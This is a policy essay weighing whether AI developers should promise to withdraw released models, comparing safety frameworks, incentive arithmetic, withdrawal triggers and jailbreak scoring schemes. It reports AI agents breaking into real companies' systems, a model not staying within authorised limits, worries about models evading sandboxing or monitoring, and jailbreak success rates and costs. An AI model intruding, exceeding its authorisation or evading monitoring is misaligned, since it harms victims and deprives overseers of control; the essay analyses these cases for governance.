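METR's comparison of twelve frameworks also covers Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and a Microsoft document with the same name as OpenAI's newer one. The comparison summarizes what the policies have in common, which is not enough evidence that any of these five companies has promised to withdraw a released model. It also used Anthropic's version 2.2, so it is out of date for the one company whose clause is certain.

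The possible exception is xAI, whose 2025 framework reportedly provides for a temporary shutdown. If it does, the provision's value depends mainly on whether xAI wrote that it "will" shut a system down or only that it "may", and on who decides when to do so.

### The wording compared

The table compares Anthropic's abandoned clause with its July 2026 policy and OpenAI's two frameworks. For each text, the "Trigger" column lists whatever comes closest to a finding that would affect a deployed model.

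| Framework | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Who decides | Weights | Does the wording bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, no longer in force) | Model needs ASL-3 protections that Anthropic cannot provide, and interim measures fall short | Withdraw the model and substitute one below the threshold | "Promptly"; no date | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delete if security falls short | Yes ("will"), but the company judges its own measures |
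| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None specific to a released model | Explain the risk in a Risk Report; delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause | None for a pause; Risk Reports every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and Trust approval in some cases | No promise to delete | Reports and the two delays bind; any other pause is discretionary |
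| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Model reaches High or Critical | Safeguards before deployment at High; halt development at Critical | Before deployment at High; none stated at Critical | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Security controls | Partly; leadership can reject the advice |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Remaining risk is too high, or a safety incident occurs | Do not deploy without more protection; "mitigate and contain" incidents | None for containment | Safety Advisory Group advises; response teams handle incidents | Encryption, monitoring and access controls | Firm on new deployments; "if necessary" for incidents |

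### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's conduct after the break-in at Hugging Face is the best available evidence of how a developer behaves when it has reason to fear its own models. OpenAI stopped several things, which are easy to confuse because news reports tend to call them all pauses.

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a model deployed internally. Of all its steps, this was the most like a withdrawal, because it stopped a use already under way. It shows that the company will interrupt its own work over a safety concern. But the decision was much easier than withdrawing a product would have been, because a company can inconvenience its staff without breaking a contract or sending customers to a competitor.

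In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios, it then paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) for two weeks. This was consistent with its frameworks. In the newer one, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI acted in line with its written rules even though this interrupted training, which is some evidence that these documents influence what the company does.

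Some experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models had already passed the Critical threshold in July, but the definition makes this hard to settle. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The break-in is relevant to the second test because the agents attacked a real company's systems, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the methods were new and how well defended the target was. A single intrusion is little evidence that a model meets the first test, which requires the ability to exploit many critical systems.

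OpenAI had described something similar under its lower threshold, High. It warned in 2025 that a model able to work autonomously for long periods might get past sandboxing or monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. So OpenAI could treat the July incident as a serious failure at High, while its critics could treat it as proof that the model had reached Critical. If the critics were right, OpenAI should have halted development weeks before it did. The disagreement also shows that by taking the narrower view of an ambiguous threshold, a developer can delay a costly response without openly breaking its rule.

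In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The decision was probably expensive, since OpenAI gave up expected sales and let competitors get ahead, and it is evidence against the view that AI companies will always put revenue first. But because the model had not been released, no customer had built anything on it that would stop working.

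GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, was already on sale, so it would have been the real test of OpenAI's willingness to withdraw a deployed model. None of the steps described above removed it from sale, and it is unclear whether OpenAI considered withdrawing it, restricted it in some smaller way or gave a reason for leaving it available.

OpenAI could have reasonably argued for keeping Sol on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without guardrails, The Indian Express reported, and customers were not supposed to have that version. If the public version's guardrails worked, the incident revealed a danger in OpenAI's testing but not necessarily in its product. However, many safeguards are designed to stop a user from asking for an attack, and they may not stop an agent that starts an attack on its own while carrying out a harmless request. The Preparedness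 Framework separates these two problems. At the High cyber threshold, it requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For large-scale internal use, it asks for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its users did not give it.

Neither OpenAI framework required the company to show publicly that Sol's guardrails would have prevented the break-in, or to explain publicly what finding would have made it take the model down. In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. It could use the rewrite to state what it will do when an incident in testing involves a model that people are already using.

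## Deciding whether to promise withdrawal in advance

A developer can withdraw its model without having promised to, so a promise is worth making only if it changes what the developer does, either when a danger appears or in the months before. Supporters of such promises think that a developer that hasn't made one will too often keep a dangerous model on sale.

### Why good intentions may not last

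In the standard economic account of this problem, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best to follow when the time comes. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. It can announce that it will not pay for flood defences there, but once people have built houses, defending them makes sense, and people who foresee this will build. The government gets a bad result even though it means well and chooses sensibly at each step. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone would notice if the government broke them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in an emergency.

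A developer faces a similar temptation. Before release, it benefits if customers, employees and regulators believe it would withdraw a dangerous model. By the time a danger appears, the developer has already had much of this benefit, and withdrawal now means losing revenue. Kydland and Prescott's government wanted what was best for the public, but a developer's motives are more mixed because other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model.

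An example with invented figures shows how large the gap can be. A developer learns that its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, leaving it on sale will cause $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Withdrawing the model would prevent all of this harm, but would cost the developer $1 billion and its users $0.5 billion. The developer would bear 10% of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business.

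| Invented example | Society as a whole | Developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided by withdrawal | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of withdrawal | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $0.5 billion | Loss of $0.8 billion |

Withdrawal would benefit society but not the developer, so the developer would keep a promise to withdraw only if breaking that promise would cost it more than $0.8 billion.

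The developer may still have been sincere when it made the promise. Suppose that at release there was a one in ten chance of such a finding. The promise would then have had an expected cost of $0.08 billion, and the developer would have gladly made it if being trusted was worth $0.1 billion. After the finding, keeping the promise costs $0.8 billion, so the developer faces a simple version of Kydland and Prescott's problem.

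In the example, society breaks even at a 15% chance of danger, where the expected harm equals the $1.5 billion cost of withdrawal. Below that, a rule requiring withdrawal does net harm. The developer's own loss from withdrawing is $0.85 billion at a 15% chance and $0.5 billion at 50%, and it disappears only when the danger is certain. The developer therefore has the strongest incentive to break its promise in doubtful cases, where withdrawal also benefits society least.

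### Preparing for a withdrawal

A promise can also be useful before anything goes wrong. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, makes the general case for promises of the form "if a model has this ability, then these protections must be in place". Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, argues that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a promise, because it imposes little burden until the ability appears. A company that expects the ability in a few years can also work backwards to decide whom to hire and what to build.

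Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and saw one of these promises in practice. In his 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the third version of the company's policy, he credits the earlier versions with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Besides good research, this required engineers to build classifiers into the company's products, other staff to handle complaints and exemption requests, and cloud partners to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks they worked together because the company had a public goal that its leaders backed.

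Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. One critic who commented on the post doubted that it would stop anyone serious, guessing that about ten hours' work would get past any model's safeguards. A researcher who had found a way past the biological-weapons filters replied that it took closer to 40 person-hours, and that Anthropic had since fixed the flaw. Even if the critic's estimate is right, the policy led Anthropic to build protections that Karnofsky believes it would otherwise have neglected.

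A withdrawal needs similar cooperation from engineers, cloud partners and customer support. Developers can prepare for one without having promised it. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, although it had dropped its withdrawal clause in February, and OpenAI built its own stopping mechanism that autumn. But Anthropic may have been drawing on preparations from the years when it had a clause, and OpenAI built its system only after its agents had broken into another company.

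Customers can also prepare if they know what might cause a model to be withdrawn. When Fable 5 went down, companies such as Notion and Netlify had to react overnight. If advance warning halved users' losses in the invented example, the chance of danger at which withdrawal becomes worthwhile would fall from 15% to 12.5%. Some customers might prefer a supplier that hadn't promised to withdraw dangerous models, but the June order showed that a government can remove a model regardless of what its developer has promised.

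### False alarms and unwelcome findings

Any rule strict enough to catch dangerous models will sometimes remove a harmless one, but it can still be worth having. In the example, four out of five withdrawals at a 20% chance of danger would turn out to be unnecessary, and society would still be better off for making all five. The rule becomes too strict if it also applies to much weaker evidence, such as the discovery of any jailbreak.

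Developers often cannot tell how strong their evidence is. When Anthropic introduced version 3, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger, and that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. A promise to withdraw any model that might be dangerous could have kept a harmless product off the market for that whole period.

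A strict promise may also discourage a developer from looking for problems. In the invented example, a developer that intends to keep its promise would be $0.8 billion better off if it never made the finding. Karnofsky describes something similar at Anthropic, where declaring that a model had crossed one of the old policy's higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. The story helps his case for changing the policy, but it is also awkward for an employee to admit about his own company.

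Later events give his explanation some support. Version 3 attached much lighter consequences to the threshold for automated AI research, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that it had based this decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

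Lighter consequences did not remove all doubt about the timing. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. If its suspicion is right, a developer can be slow to recognise that it has crossed a threshold even when little depends on it. The remedy is to let outsiders do some of the checking, since weakening the promise only reduces the developer's temptation to delay.

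### The argument from collective action

Anthropic dropped its old promises mainly because it has competitors, whereas the objections so far would apply even to a company with none. In the introduction to version 3, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do, but the old policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not anyone else did the same. If it paused while rivals carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

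If the company goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish how its abilities and protections compare with theirs. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Karnofsky goes further in his defence, saying that a voluntary pause was never a main purpose of safety frameworks. METR's original proposal in 2023 had an escape clause that let a developer continue if rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had exhausted other ways of stopping them. Karnofsky regrets that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had made an unconditional promise.

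He also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone. A developer that follows its rules will pause when it can no longer show that its model is safe, which may be long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected such a company to look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a company near the front of the race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down.

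Karnofsky believes that a unilateral pause could someday be right. He has a private document describing the circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could turn them into a rule. A good rule makes later mistakes less likely, but a bad one can get in the way of the right decision. He worries that staff will follow only the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable, or turn against safety work altogether. He argues that the best promises set goals that are ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worthwhile.

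One of Anthropic's new goals offers a little evidence that a public goal can work without a threat to stop development. The company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. But Anthropic set the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, and meeting it did not require the company to give up a product.

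### What the critics answer

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. If every developer reasons this way, each can justify continuing because the others do, and nobody stops. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that all slow down but gains by carrying on itself.

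Karnofsky rejects the comparison. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity rather than show restraint themselves. He wrote this in February 2026 and acknowledged that it could change. By the end of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adjust. His statement makes Karnofsky's assumption about rivals less certain, though it is far from an agreement to slow down.

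Other critics are angrier about how Anthropic presented the old promise. The commenter who doubted the jailbreak protections wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. In his view, a company that can change its promise at any time has not committed itself to anything. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then uses a clause in its privacy policy to change the promise and shares them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier assurances the critic had quoted, replied that he had been describing what the policy clearly required at the time. He said he had always expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation, which now looked very unlikely.

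Karnofsky answers that changing the policy was hard. He began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, and it took a year. That difficulty was real, but it came from people inside the company, not from the rules. Version 3.4 requires the board to approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and requires Anthropic to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. There is no waiting period, so the company could drop an inconvenient promise on the day it fell due if the board agreed. Kydland and Prescott advised making rules slow to change, and a withdrawal promise without a notice period lacks that protection.

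It is also unclear whether a developer suffers much for abandoning a promise early. Anthropic removed its withdrawal clause in February, and by June investors had valued the company at $965 billion. But Anthropic changed its policy before it had to act on it. Breaking a promise during an emergency, when people have already been hurt, would probably harm a developer far more.

Some defenders of the company would rather judge it by its record. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral promises among several complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied by listing costly choices the company had made, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced some of them. Outsiders can learn something about the company's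 present leaders from a good record, but little about which danger would make those leaders withdraw a popular model, or what their successors would do once the company has public shareholders.

### Withdrawing a model is easier than pausing development

The collective-action argument is much stronger against a promise to stop developing AI than against a promise to withdraw one product. A developer that stops training falls further behind every month, but one that withdraws a released model can keep training the next one and sell the previous one in the meantime, as Anthropic sold Opus 4.8 in June. It loses revenue and perhaps some customers, which may slow its research, but it should still be among the leaders after a few weeks' suspension. Anthropic's policy treats development and deployment together, so when the company gave up the promise to stop development, which might have made it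 lose the race, it also gave up the promise to withdraw a product, which would have hurt it much less.

Karnofsky's own test also favours the less demanding promise. He objected that some of the old policy's requirements, such as protecting weights against the most capable governments, were unachievable. Withdrawal is plainly achievable, because Anthropic did it in an evening. It is still unclear whether anyone can write a trigger for withdrawal that remains worthwhile.

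Recent events suggest that developers have some room to slow down despite competition. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic slowed down alone even though it had written that it could not commit to doing so. The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act well without a promise, and makes it harder to argue that a suspension of similar length would be ruinous.

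Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few did so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in the practice. If this is right, the first developer to make a credible withdrawal promise might gain recruits as well as lose sales. Anthropic's policy also includes a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. It is debatable whether a competitor's withdrawal promise would count as such a protection.

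OpenAI would leave more of the problem to governments. In June 2026, it argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Karnofsky agreed in his Carnegie paper that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits. The critic of version 3 thinks the AI safety community should have pressed for direct limits from the start. None of this is a reason to delay a promise. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do, so a company that shows withdrawal is practical makes a law requiring it more likely.

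### How long a withdrawal keeps an ability out of reach

If rivals soon offer the same dangerous ability, withdrawing the model prevents less harm. Suppose that in the invented example a quarter of the harm would happen anyway through other models. Withdrawal then prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm, which only just covers its cost. If half would happen anyway, the chance that the model is dangerous has to reach 30% before withdrawal is worthwhile.

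Withdrawing a model keeps a dangerous ability from the public at most until open-weight models gain it, because their users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. If that lag held for the ability in question, withdrawing a model at release would keep the ability from the public for about four months. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so nearly all of this time was left. A developer that discovered a danger three months after release could gain about a month, and after six months it might gain nothing.

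The four-month estimate is for models' general abilities, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months, but he is comparing countries, not open and closed models.

Closed rivals may catch up sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to have abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Fable 5, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. The government could hold back both companies, but neither company could have held back the other by promising to withdraw its own model. Still, a closed rival is a full substitute only if its safeguards fail too, because someone who has lost a jailbroken model gains little from another company's model that refuses the same request.

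A few months' delay can be valuable if defenders can use it. They can repair software flaws but are unlikely to rebuild a country's defences against biological weapons in that time. The delay matters least when the danger is the model's own behaviour. If a model attacks other companies' systems while carrying out harmless requests, withdrawing it stops those attacks, and a rival's equally capable model may not have the same fault. The collective-action argument therefore gives a developer almost no reason to keep such a model running.

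### Four possible positions

A developer can choose among four positions, which differ in how much they leave undecided until a model is found to be dangerous. An unconditional promise here is a promise to withdraw the model whenever a specified finding occurs, regardless of the losses withdrawal would cause, the alternatives or the state of the competition.

| Position | Before a danger appears | When a danger appears | Outcome in the invented example |
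|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | The developer prepares only if it wants to | It decides freely | It withdraws only if its leaders accept a loss of $0.8 billion |
| Promise to keep the ability to withdraw | It builds and tests the means | It decides freely | The same loss deters it, but it can act quickly if it chooses or if a government orders it to |
| Conditional promise to withdraw | It also publishes its conditions | It must withdraw if they are met | It withdraws at a 15% chance of danger or more, provided that breaking the promise costs over $0.85 billion |
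| Unconditional promise to withdraw | It also publishes the finding that counts | It must withdraw | If a finding with a 5% chance of danger counts, society pays $1.5 billion to avoid $0.5 billion of expected harm |

There is almost no argument against promising to keep the ability to withdraw a model. The promise loses the developer no sales, gives competitors no advantage and creates little reason to avoid finding problems. Every frontier developer that hosts its own models should be willing to make it. But it does not change the developer's incentives when a model is found to be dangerous, so a company that makes only this promise still faces the harder question of whether to commit to withdrawing the model.

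The conditional promise is the better choice for a developer that wants others to rely on it, as long as outsiders can check the conditions. A condition such as "unless competitors are behaving irresponsibly" would nearly always let the developer avoid withdrawing. A safer condition is that withdrawal would prevent a substantial part of the harm, which takes competition into account directly and depends on evidence about particular models. Anthropic's present promise to delay if it is far ahead shows how little a condition about competitors may achieve. Its November announcement may mean that it will soon have a model capable enough for the promise to apply, but Amodei thinks the leading developers are only months apart.

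METR's 2023 escape clause required a developer that used it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that continuing was no longer safe. Version 3 only partly keeps this useful requirement. Karnofsky now fears that such an announcement would alarm nobody and that other companies would learn from it that they could scrap their promises. He may be right about the public reaction, but the announcement would still let employees, customers and regulators see that the developer had decided to keep a dangerous model on sale, and it would make it harder to decide that for convenience.

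An unconditional promise to withdraw a model makes sense for a much narrower set of findings. If a deployed model is causing serious harm through its own actions and its developer cannot contain it, there is little doubt about the danger, and a rival is unlikely to offer a model with the same fault. For most other findings, a developer that kept such a promise would withdraw too many harmless models, and a developer under pressure would probably break it.

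## Defining the finding that triggers withdrawal

A developer that promises to withdraw a model "found to be dangerous" has to decide what counts as such a finding. At least five kinds of discovery could qualify. Ending access helps with four of them but does little about the fifth, theft of the model's weights.

### Five kinds of finding

Sometimes a dangerous ability is discovered only after a model's release, as happened with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes a report from late September 2026 in which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.3 could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic's own tests gave similar results, though it competes with Zhipu and so has an interest in the outcome.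 GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, and Mythos did so in 56. If Zhipu had kept the weights private, it could have ended everyone's access to this ability.

A developer may also know about a dangerous ability and rely on safeguards that then fail. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four frontier models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Ending access to a model with such a weakness stops everyone from exploiting it, including people the developer could not have identified.

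Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for is different, because no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A trigger for misbehaviour should say whether it covers harm that a model causes because it has a false picture of its situation. It probably should if the released version could make the same mistake, since the victims suffer equally whether or not the model was mistaken. Withdrawal stops the behaviour if it also covers the developer's internal uses.

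The fourth kind of finding is that harm has already occurred, as when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's production systems in July. Withdrawal can prevent the harm from happening again. There is little doubt in such cases that something serious happened, but investigators may still have to establish which model did it and whether customers can use the same version. A developer could adopt a legal definition of a reportable incident, so that the same event would require it both to report the incident and to withdraw the model.

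If an intruder copies a hosted model's weights onto other machines, withdrawing the model leaves the stolen copy running. The thief doesn't have to run the developer's classifiers and can remove the model's refusal training. When Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusal training, the model's refusal rate dropped to 6%. The thief would still need a great deal of computing power, but withdrawal doesn't affect that. Withdrawal may even make matters worse by taking the model away from people who would have used it to find and repair the flaws the thief is looking for. A theft should therefore trigger withdrawal only if the intruder is still getting at the weights through the systems that serve customers. Otherwise, the developer should first warn governments and likely victims.

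### Shown to be dangerous, or not shown to be safe

A clause can require withdrawal when the developer determines that a model is dangerous, or unless the developer can show that it is safe. The wording matters most when nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, which is usually the case in the first days after a report. Under the first wording, a developer that never finishes its investigation never has to withdraw the model. Under the second, it might have to withdraw a product because of a rumour it can't disprove.

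Anthropic's old policy used the stricter standard for its capability thresholds, and the company looked for ways to make it workable. Anthropic would rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research if it had evidence that a model could not independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. A simple test like this lets a developer rule out danger with little effort, but only until models pass it. The developer then has to argue from less clear evidence, as Anthropic found with biological weapons.

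Another way to make the stricter standard practical is to write down in advance why the model is supposed to be safe. A safety case does this as a structured argument in which each claim rests on stated evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets one out for offensive hacking abilities and argues that explicit reasoning shows exactly where people disagree. It would also help in deciding whether a finding should trigger withdrawal. Suppose a developer released a model on the published claim that jailbreaking it for a serious cyberattack takes weeks of expert work. If someone then reports doing it in an afternoon, the developer can dispute the report but can't easily argue that it is irrelevant.

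Until there is credible evidence of a problem, the developer can rely on the assessment it made before release. Once a competent tester has confirmed a severe finding, the burden of proof should probably shift, so that the developer has to rule out the danger to keep serving the model. This avoids withdrawals over rumours and prevents the developer from gaining by leaving its investigation unfinished.

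### Dangerous in itself, or more dangerous than the alternatives

A trigger can be absolute, depending only on what the model can do or has done, or comparative, depending on how much the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. A comparative trigger needs a baseline, and *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question on which companies might benefit from a common practice. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

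The comparative approach accounts for the harm that other models would cause anyway, but its baseline shifts as developers release new models. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, a jailbreak that gave the public Mythos-level exploits added less risk than it would have in June. If each developer compares its model with the last dangerous release, the level of danger that everyone tolerates can rise without anyone deciding that it should.

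A comparative trigger can also be circular. If one technique jailbreaks every leading model at once, each developer could point out that its rivals' models give the same help, and nobody would have to withdraw anything. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities, instead gives a jailbreak a higher score when it affects more companies and models, with up to 40% of the score depending on those two counts. A comparative trigger can avoid the problem by excluding from the baseline anything an attacker can get only by jailbreaking another hosted model.

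Even with a well-chosen baseline, someone must estimate how much a model adds. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how much AI would change the figures in one model of an attack. They did this twice, discussing their disagreements in between, and their confidence varied widely. Giving the same tasks to other models, as Anthropic did with Amazon's report, removes only some of this uncertainty.

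A sensible commitment would use both comparative and absolute measures. For misuse, a comparative measure is usually right, provided the developer names the comparison models and tests them. The measure for a model's own behaviour should be absolute, because a rival model's ability to do the same thing doesn't excuse it. Developers may also want an absolute limit on help with weapons that could kill thousands, since misjudging what other models can do could lead to great harm.

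### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic's post of 30 June 2026 included a proposal for measuring jailbreaks comparatively. Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which findings were most urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
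- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique in the first place.

In a fuller draft from early July, Anthropic grades jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level intended to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if a single output is alarming enough on its own, but they may not lower it.

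Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely deployed software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high. Finding it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two other examples from the draft. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and an attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

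In November the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a very similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes the resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as Forum members but doesn't mention Amazon, so it is unclear whether this is the standard Anthropic set out to draft with all three companies. The framework is a proposal, open for comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, and no developer has to act on its ratings.

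The Forum scores each criterion from zero to three and renames some of them. Capability gain and "capability scope" measure how serious a jailbreak is, while "ease of deployment" and "ease of discovery" measure how likely people are to use it. The capability gain score sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't be rated serious just because it is easy to discover and deploy.

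Two hypothetical reports show why this limit is needed. In the first, someone posts a prompt online that gets a hosted model to attack one old flaw in web software. The prompt works immediately, even for a beginner, but free tools already do the same thing. In the second, a security company privately reports a technique that gives an expert nearly all of the unprotected model's ability to find unknown flaws and write malware. The expert has to guide the model through most of the work, and the company needed a privileged research account to discover the technique.

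| Invented report | Capability gain | Capability scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt, one old flaw | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Private technique, broad expert help | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The simple sums are almost equal, although only the private technique is dangerous. The public prompt has a capability gain of zero, so it adds nothing to what an attacker already has. Anthropic's draft would rate it CJS-0, and the developer could fix it routinely.

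The private technique also shows why a withdrawal trigger shouldn't depend on the total alone. Its discovery score is low only because the security company has kept the details private. If they leaked, that score could rise from zero to three in a day, while the scores for gain and scope stayed the same. Gain and scope are therefore the better guide to whether a model might have to be withdrawn, and the other two scores suggest how much time the developer has.

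Neither scheme ties any score to withdrawal. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer could go further by promising to withdraw a model when a jailbreak has the highest gain score, works across several kinds of attack and has no fix within a stated number of hours. It would need other triggers for biological risks and for the model's own behaviour, because both schemes cover only jailbreaks for cyberattacks.

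It also matters who does the scoring. Anthropic proposed its criteria just after losing Fable 5 over a report that, by its own tests, would score close to zero for capability gain. The criterion is still a good one, but a company in that position shouldn't be the only judge of whether a finding meets it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, draws on his experience of reporting jailbreaks as the head of FAR.AI. It says that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee to act at all.

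### Test results, incidents and judgement

A trigger that depends on a test result is the easiest for outsiders to check. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, publishes one company's tests of many models. In its November results, single jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. No developer could promise a rate of zero, so it would have to choose a threshold, and a model just below the threshold is hardly safer than one just above it.

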